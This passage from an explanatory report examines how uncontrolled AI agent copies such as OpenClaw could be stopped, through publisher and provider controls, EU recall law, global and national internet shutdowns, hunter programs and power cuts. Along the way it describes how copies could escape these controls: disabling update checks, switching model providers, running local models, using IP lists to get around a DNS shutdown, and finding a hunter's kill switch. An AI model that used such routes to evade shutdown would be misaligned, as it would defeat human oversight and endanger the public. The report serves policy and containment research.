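The owner of a network of agents can combine these methods. Reid and colleagues describe an intermediate case where several organisations run agents in a shared environment under common rules. Each can stop its own agents but needs the others to stop theirs. With OpenClaw, the number of parties that have to act may be in the millions.

Nobody knows how many copies of OpenClaw there are. *ASTELD* (2026), a study that classifies AI agents, gives about 500,000 reachable from the internet in late March 2026. Claw Times traces this figure to a live search by Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks, who had found 230,000 the week before. The United Nations University's *From Laptop to Organization* gives 135,000 for early 2026. These counts leave out copies that strangers cannot reach, even though OpenClaw's designers meant it to run privately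 on its owner's machine. *Agents Unleashed* reports millions of installations within days of the program's sudden success in January, but many people may have tried it once and removed it.

The publisher does not have a list either. By default, each copy checks with the publisher once a day for a newer version, but according to OpenClaw's *Usage telemetry and update checks*, the request contains no identifier for the machine or the installation. The publisher can include a short notice in its reply, which it could use to urge owners to switch the agent off, but it cannot switch the agent off for them.

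It could also publish a new version that does nothing, but this would probably reach only a minority of copies unless owners installed it themselves. OpenClaw's *Automatic updates* says that automatic installation is off unless the owner turns it on, and even then the owner can postpone an update by an hour or turn off the checks. The setting is in an ordinary file on the host, so an agent with permission to edit its owner's files could turn off the checks too. The guide *OpenClaw* explains that OpenClaw is free software under the MIT licence, so other people can publish modified versions. Many do, and owners might prefer one of those.

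Model providers have more power over running copies, because most owners lack the hardware to run a capable model themselves. Anthropic used some of this power in April 2026 when, according to the *OpenClaw / Claude Subscriber Research Brief*, it stopped letting people run OpenClaw and similar tools on an ordinary Claude subscription. Owners could keep their copies running by paying for each request, though this could raise a heavy user's bill from $200 a month to more than $1,000.

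If Anthropic had refused OpenClaw's requests entirely, owners could have switched models. OpenRouter's *OpenClaw* lists 390 models that the agent has used through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. OpenRouter could block all this traffic, but owners could then send requests to the providers directly.

Some owners could also do without a provider by running a model at home with a program such as Ollama. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) searched the internet daily for a year and found publicly accessible Ollama installations at 152,137 different addresses. The number of these installations at any one time was probably much lower, because addresses change, but the search also missed private installations.

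The table shows what each party can do about OpenClaw.

| Who acts | What they can switch off | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Its own downloads, and copies that accept its automatic updates | Other installed copies and modified versions |
| Model provider | Every request that uses its models | Copies that change provider or use a local model |
| Hosting company | Copies on the servers it rents out | Copies on owners' own machines |
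| Owner | The owner's own copy and keys | Everyone else's copies |

Removing every copy requires every owner to act, and some will not hear about the problem or will not care. If 90 per cent of 500,000 owners respond to a warning, 50,000 copies remain. If those copies depend on two or three model providers, the providers could stop more of them than a second warning would.

### Withdrawal and recall in EU law

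Article 3 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines withdrawal narrowly, as trying to prevent a system that is still in the supply chain from being offered on the market. A recall aims to get a system back from the organisations that use it, take it out of service or disable it. Withdrawing OpenClaw in this sense would end downloads but leave every installed copy running, and only a recall would cover those copies.

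Article 20 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as those that help choose job applicants or decide who gets credit. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. It must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using the system. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

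The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. During 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, so neither article is binding yet. The European Commission, however, has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026, and Article 93 lets it ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

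A provider with a duty to recall can do little more than publish a notice about downloaded weights or installed agents, because the duty gives it no new power over them. The Act also exempts most free and open-source systems, unless somebody puts them on the market for a high-risk use or they fall under its bans or transparency rules.

Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, a company that uses a high-risk system and has reason to think it dangerous will have to suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. Somebody who runs an agent for purely personal purposes has no such duty and can ignore the recall notice without breaking the Act.

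## Cutting the network itself

A recall notice does not stop a copy whose owner ignores it, and an uncontrolled copy has no responsible owner to notify. If such copies use the internet to spread and coordinate, governments might consider turning it off. A Vox article suggested that killing a rogue AI "might require killing the internet, or large parts of it."

In November 2025, RAND, where Baran designed his network, published an assessment of this idea, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025). Vermeer considers an AI that has spread around the world and poses an imminent threat to the US government or to human well-being on a large scale. He limits himself to measures that could have a global effect and might be carried out by the United States alone, at short notice: shutting down the internet, setting off electromagnetic pulses, and releasing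 other programs to fight the AI.

The internet splits messages into packets, as Baran's network would have done, but some of its parts are more centralised than his design. Vermeer looks at three targets: the routes, the names, and the buildings and cables that traffic passes through.

### Withdrawing the routes

The internet consists of many networks, each run by one organisation, such as a telephone company, a university or a cloud provider. The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) is the set of rules these networks use to exchange information about which addresses they can reach.

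Suppose a university announces its block of 65,536 addresses to the company that connects it to the internet. The company passes the announcement to neighbouring networks, which pass it on in turn, until networks on the other side of the world have a route to the university. If the university withdraws the announcement, the withdrawal spreads the same way, and networks elsewhere no longer have a route to it. The university's computers still work and can still reach one another.

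Baran's stations learned routes by measuring the traffic that passed through them. BGP networks mostly rely on the routes their neighbours announce, so a false or missing announcement can make working machines unreachable.

Large companies called Tier 1 providers run the backbone of the internet. Vermeer expects that if they all withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. They could also refuse new routes and ignore their neighbours' withdrawals, so that traffic kept following routes that no longer worked. This happened by accident during a major outage in 2020.

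The US government would have to control nearly all of these companies at the same time, and Vermeer thinks most are probably based abroad. Nobody publishes a complete list of them. Controlling only the American ones might cut the United States off from the rest of the world, but the copies elsewhere could continue to spread. Monitoring systems would also detect such a large change and might automatically reverse it.

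BGPsec, a newer security system, could make a shutdown easier. It lets networks check route announcements against digital certificates, which ultimately depend on five regional registries. Anyone who controlled the certificates could revoke those of the Tier 1 providers, and every network that checks them would then reject the providers' routes. But few networks use BGPsec. In a small 2022 survey of organisations interested in routing security, only 15 per cent had reviewed or tested it.

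Vermeer's greatest concern is that a capable AI might set up its own routes through smaller networks and private connections that still worked.

### Removing the names

Computers find one another by numerical addresses, but people use names. The domain name system, or DNS, translates between them. When someone looks up a German website, their computer asks a resolver, a machine usually run by their internet provider. If the resolver has no stored answer, it takes three steps:

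1. It asks a root server where to find the servers for names ending in .de.
2. It asks one of those servers where to find the website's own name server.
3. It asks the website's name server for the numerical address.

The resolver keeps the answers for a time, so it seldom needs to ask a root server.

Twelve organisations operate the 13 DNS root servers, which have nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Nine are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer considers DNS an easier target than BGP because one government and three of its allies could reach every operator. Stored answers would keep names working at first, but he expects most lookups to fail after about a day. Some administrators keep their own copies of the root servers' list, which they could use instead.

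In May 2026, DENIC, the registry for .de names, began to produce invalid signatures while replacing the keys it uses to sign its records. *Natural disasters and government interference* (Ohlsen, 2026) describes how resolvers around the world that check signatures rejected every request for a .de website until DENIC corrected the problem late that night. Pages failed to load and email bounced, though only the signatures were faulty. Vermeer had set aside attacks on these signatures because few resolvers checked them. The incident suggests that such attacks deserve more attention, at least as a way to disrupt human users.

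Agents depend less on domain names than people do. Like a bot in a peer-to-peer botnet, a copy could keep a list of other hosts' numerical addresses. A list of 10,000 addresses takes 40 kilobytes, less space than BobClaw's text files. Shutting down DNS might therefore stop most people from using the internet while the copies continued to use it.

### Closing exchanges and cutting cables

Internet exchange points are places where networks connect to exchange traffic. More than 1,000 of them have at least two connected networks. Undersea cables carry over 99 per cent of traffic between continents, and more than 600 are active or planned.

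Traffic is much more concentrated than these numbers suggest. Vermeer estimates that an attack on the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt a large majority of internet traffic.

But disrupting most traffic doesn't necessarily disconnect most hosts. Large companies have private links that bypass the exchanges, and some own undersea cables. Satellites and the connections within each country would also remain. Vermeer thinks even closing every exchange would probably slow global traffic rather than stop it.

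A slower connection would affect some agents much more than others. Suppose two hosts can normally exchange 10 megabits per second, and the cuts reduce this to 1 per cent of that rate. Sending the 54 gigabytes of Qwen3.6-27B would then take 50 days instead of half a day. Sending BobClaw's 50 kilobytes of text would take four seconds, and a short message between copies would take less. The cuts would therefore make it much harder for copies that carry their own weights to spread over long distances, but would hardly affect their ability to coordinate.

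Thousands of people at hundreds of sites would have to unplug equipment to disconnect the exchanges and cables properly, and nearly every government would have to agree. Vermeer also considers explosives and power cuts, but concludes that there are probably too many exchanges to destroy without international cooperation.

### Why a cut would only contain the copies

All three methods act on the links between hosts, not on the hosts themselves. Vermeer stresses that even a successful shutdown would contain a rogue AI but not eradicate it. People would still have to remove the copies, and organise this without the internet.

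A cut would stop copies that it separated from their model provider or from the server that renews their leases. Copies with their own weights and GPUs would keep running, and could still spread to other machines on the same local network. So a cut works best against copies that responders could have stopped more easily by cancelling a key.

The cut also has to last a long time. Suppose there are 1,000 copies that carry their own weights, and the average copy lasts a week before somebody removes it. If the cut prevents all copying and responders keep up their usual pace, the last copy will disappear after about seven and a half weeks on average. But responders use the internet to find infected machines, share instructions and send software. If losing the internet halves the rate of removal, the average rises to about 15 weeks. Reconnecting after two weeks would leave about 135 copies at the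 usual pace and 370 at half that pace.

### National shutdowns

Governments often shut down the internet within their own borders, but nobody has shut it down globally. Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026) describes several recent shutdowns, based on the company's own measurements of web traffic. An earlier Cloudflare review covered Tanzania's shutdown during the October 2025 election. Israel Hayom's *Iran escalates internet blackout targets Starlink to crush protests* (2026) gives the length of Egypt's 2011 shutdown, a well-known early example.

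| Shutdown | Length | Effect on traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 2011 | 6 days | Country unreachable from abroad |
| Tanzania, October 2025 | About 26 hours | Fell by more than 90% |
| Uganda, January 2026 | Just over 4 days before a partial return | Fell almost to zero |
| Iran, January 2026 | About 19 days, with brief interruptions | Fell almost to zero |
| Republic of Congo, March 2026 | About 60 hours | Fell almost to zero |
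| Iran, February to May 2026 | 88 days | Fell to well under 1% |

A national shutdown is much easier than a global one because the government can give orders to the few companies that carry the country's traffic. In Iran, one state company handles the vast majority of international traffic. The director of the monitoring group NetBlocks, quoted by Desmarais (2026), said the authorities used an automated kill switch and stopped communications almost instantly. But traffic measurements in *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* (Madory, 2026) show that the shutdown took longer. Traffic began to plummet at 16:30 UTC on 8 January and had nearly stopped by 18:45. Palisade's chain of agents could have made two more copies in those two and a quarter hours.

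Egypt had withdrawn its routes, which made the whole country unreachable. Iran left about 98 per cent of its ordinary addresses in the world's routing tables and blocked the traffic to them instead, which let the authorities keep selected people online. In March, Iran's foreign minister gave an American television interview over Zoom while millions of Iranians were offline, and when asked why he had internet access, he said he was "the voice of Iranians" (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

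Activists had smuggled terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, into Iran, and these also kept working outside the areas where the government jammed them.

Even a little remaining traffic can be enough for some purposes. According to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026), Bitcoin activity in Iran was about 20 per cent of its usual level near the start of the shutdown but had passed 75 per cent by the end. Total internet traffic had meanwhile fallen below 1 per cent. The figures do not show how many people made the payments or whether ordinary households could reach their accounts. A Bitcoin payment takes only a few hundred bytes, and a message between two agents might be just as small.

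Any government that cut the internet to contain AI agents would want similar exceptions for hospitals, banks and its own responders. A copy of an agent on an exempted machine could still communicate with the outside world and pass messages to copies that were cut off. More exceptions would make a shutdown easier for people to bear but less effective at containing the agents.

Iran had built a domestic network to keep services running during such a cut, but it did not work as planned. *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026), by IODA, a monitoring project at Georgia Tech, cites a report that the January shutdown seemed rushed because it also disabled the domestic network and the SIM cards of exempted users. Both had kept working during a shutdown in 2025. CircleID's *The Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) adds that systems for sending one-time passwords failed because they relied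 on text-message services abroad. Anyone who needed a code to log in would have been locked out, even from a service inside Iran.

In August 2026 Iran's communications minister acknowledged that the wartime restrictions had caused direct losses and reduced revenue in the technology sector and the digital economy, according to MTV Lebanon's *وزير الاتصالات الإيرانية* ("The Iranian communications minister"). Internet use did not immediately return to normal after reconnection. Ohlsen reports that traffic returned to 40 per cent of its earlier level on 27 May, rose as high as 90 per cent, then settled at about 59 per cent.

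Iran's second shutdown lasted 88 days, or nearly 13 weeks. In the example of 1,000 copies, this would be long enough to remove every copy at the usual pace, but probably not at half that pace. Iran also shows that a government can maintain such a cut for months, though it did so against its own population while the rest of the world stayed online. In a global shutdown, there would be no unaffected countries to supply goods, make payments or repair equipment.

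### Electromagnetic pulses and hunter programs

A nuclear explosion at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics attached to them. Unlike an internet shutdown, the pulse could remove copies of an agent by destroying their hosts.

Vermeer doubts that electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions would work. Nobody knows how much damage a pulse would do to computers in real buildings, and a windowless building with metal walls reduces the field to about a tenth. Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. They would also damage power grids and computers that responders need. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of an attack and retaliate. If responders knew where an AI was running,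 cutting the power there would do less harm.

Vermeer also considers two kinds of program that would spread from host to host, like the AI they were meant to stop. "Digital vermin" would use up computing power so that the AI could not use it. A "hunter/killer AI" would search for copies of the AI and delete them. He considers these programs more likely to work than pulses or a global shutdown, but still highly speculative.

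His main worry is how to control the hunter. If it always waits for human approval, it may be too slow to defeat a rogue AI, but if it acts freely, it may become a second rogue AI. The hunter's makers could build in a kill switch, but the rogue AI might find and use it. But a hunter could use whole data centres, while a rogue AI might have to steal computing power from scattered machines.

Vermeer suggests using both methods, releasing the hunters first and cutting the internet afterwards. The order matters because the hunters would need working connections to reach the copies.

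### What players did in exercises

Any of these measures would require officials to decide quickly and with little information. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of Robot Insurgency, a two-hour RAND exercise first held in spring 2025. Fifty people, 17 of them current or former US officials and the rest analysts, played the president's senior security advisers.

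In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, water systems and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

The players' choices depended heavily on who they thought was behind the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for a possible move against Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They could not do both, so uncertainty about the attacker made any large measure harder to decide on. They found some steps that made sense in either case, including isolating data centres that might be compromised.

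In every run, the players wanted to shut down infected systems and disconnect critical infrastructure, but they doubted that the government could do it. Private companies own most of the equipment, some of it imported, and nobody had a list of what to unplug first. Players in one run pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and internet systems they needed to coordinate. All four groups wanted a way to contact China about such an AI to be in place before any crisis.

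Many players thought the agents had spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible. RAND wrote that spread into the story, so the exercise is not evidence that real agents would spread that far. It shows how people make decisions in such a situation, but it doesn't show how the situation would unfold.

The same caution applies to a Washington exercise based on *AI 2027*, a published scenario of rapid AI progress. One participant later wrote that an AI had openly gone rogue and the players had agreed to unplug all the servers internationally, which took them a few months to do properly. By then, a highly capable AI was hiding on a few computers, and most of the players concluded they had lost.

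They concluded this because they thought the AI would outwit everyone, which the exercise could not test. The delay is more informative, since it came partly from the players' own decisions. They had also switched off the other AI systems that might have helped them find the hidden one. If Vermeer is right that hunter programs are among the more promising tools, turning off every AI at the start could be a mistake.

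### Local networks and local power

Vermeer left out measures such as dividing up networks and cutting power to data centres because they lack global reach. He thinks local options are probably essential to a wider strategy, and he concludes that governments that plan together in advance could rely on rapid local and national action instead of one drastic global step.

Segmentation divides a network into separate parts. If a company has 1,000 computers that can all connect to one another, a copy on one of them can try to break into the other 999. If the company divides the network into ten segments of 100, with checkpoints between them, the copy can directly attack only 99 and has to get through a checkpoint to reach the rest. The Toronto group's worm did not face such barriers.

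A company can also disconnect an infected segment, or its whole building, without asking anyone else. This costs far less than a national shutdown and contains the agent just as well if all the copies are still inside. Segments are much easier to set up before an incident than during one.

Cutting power stops the copies, which cutting links does not. Responders need to know which building to cut off, and large data centres have batteries and generators, so the operator usually has to shut down the machines as well. Cutting power also stops everything else running in the building. In March 2026, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged another in Bahrain. Ohlsen reports that at the end of April the Emirates site still could not reliably serve customers. Amazon had urged customers in the area to back up their data or move to other regions.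 An agent with the right credentials could also back up its data or move if it had enough warning.

Responders who turn off a data centre to stop an agent may also disconnect people who have never used that data centre directly. Filterwatch's *Under Fire* (2026) describes how power failures at several Iranian data centres disrupted the country's domestic network and cut off home fibre internet users.

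A larger power cut reaches more hosts but still misses some. On 16 March 2026 Cuba's entire national grid failed, and Cloudflare found that internet traffic fell by about 65 per cent. When the grid failed again five days later, traffic fell by up to 77 per cent. The remaining traffic presumably came from places with batteries or generators.

*Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) nevertheless quotes an Iranian deputy communications minister as saying that if Starlink spread widely, the government could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead. A power cut would also stop banks, hospitals and water pumps, while Starlink terminals with batteries or generators might stay online. Digital Impact Lab thinks the deputy minister mainly wanted to discourage people from buying terminals.

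Agents that run their own models need much more electricity than a satellite terminal, so a power cut would affect them more. A small generator could supply two large GPUs, but somebody would have to keep it fuelled. On most home computers, a copy of the agent would stop as soon as the power failed, but its weights would remain on the disk. If the program was set to start with the computer, it would run again when the power came back.
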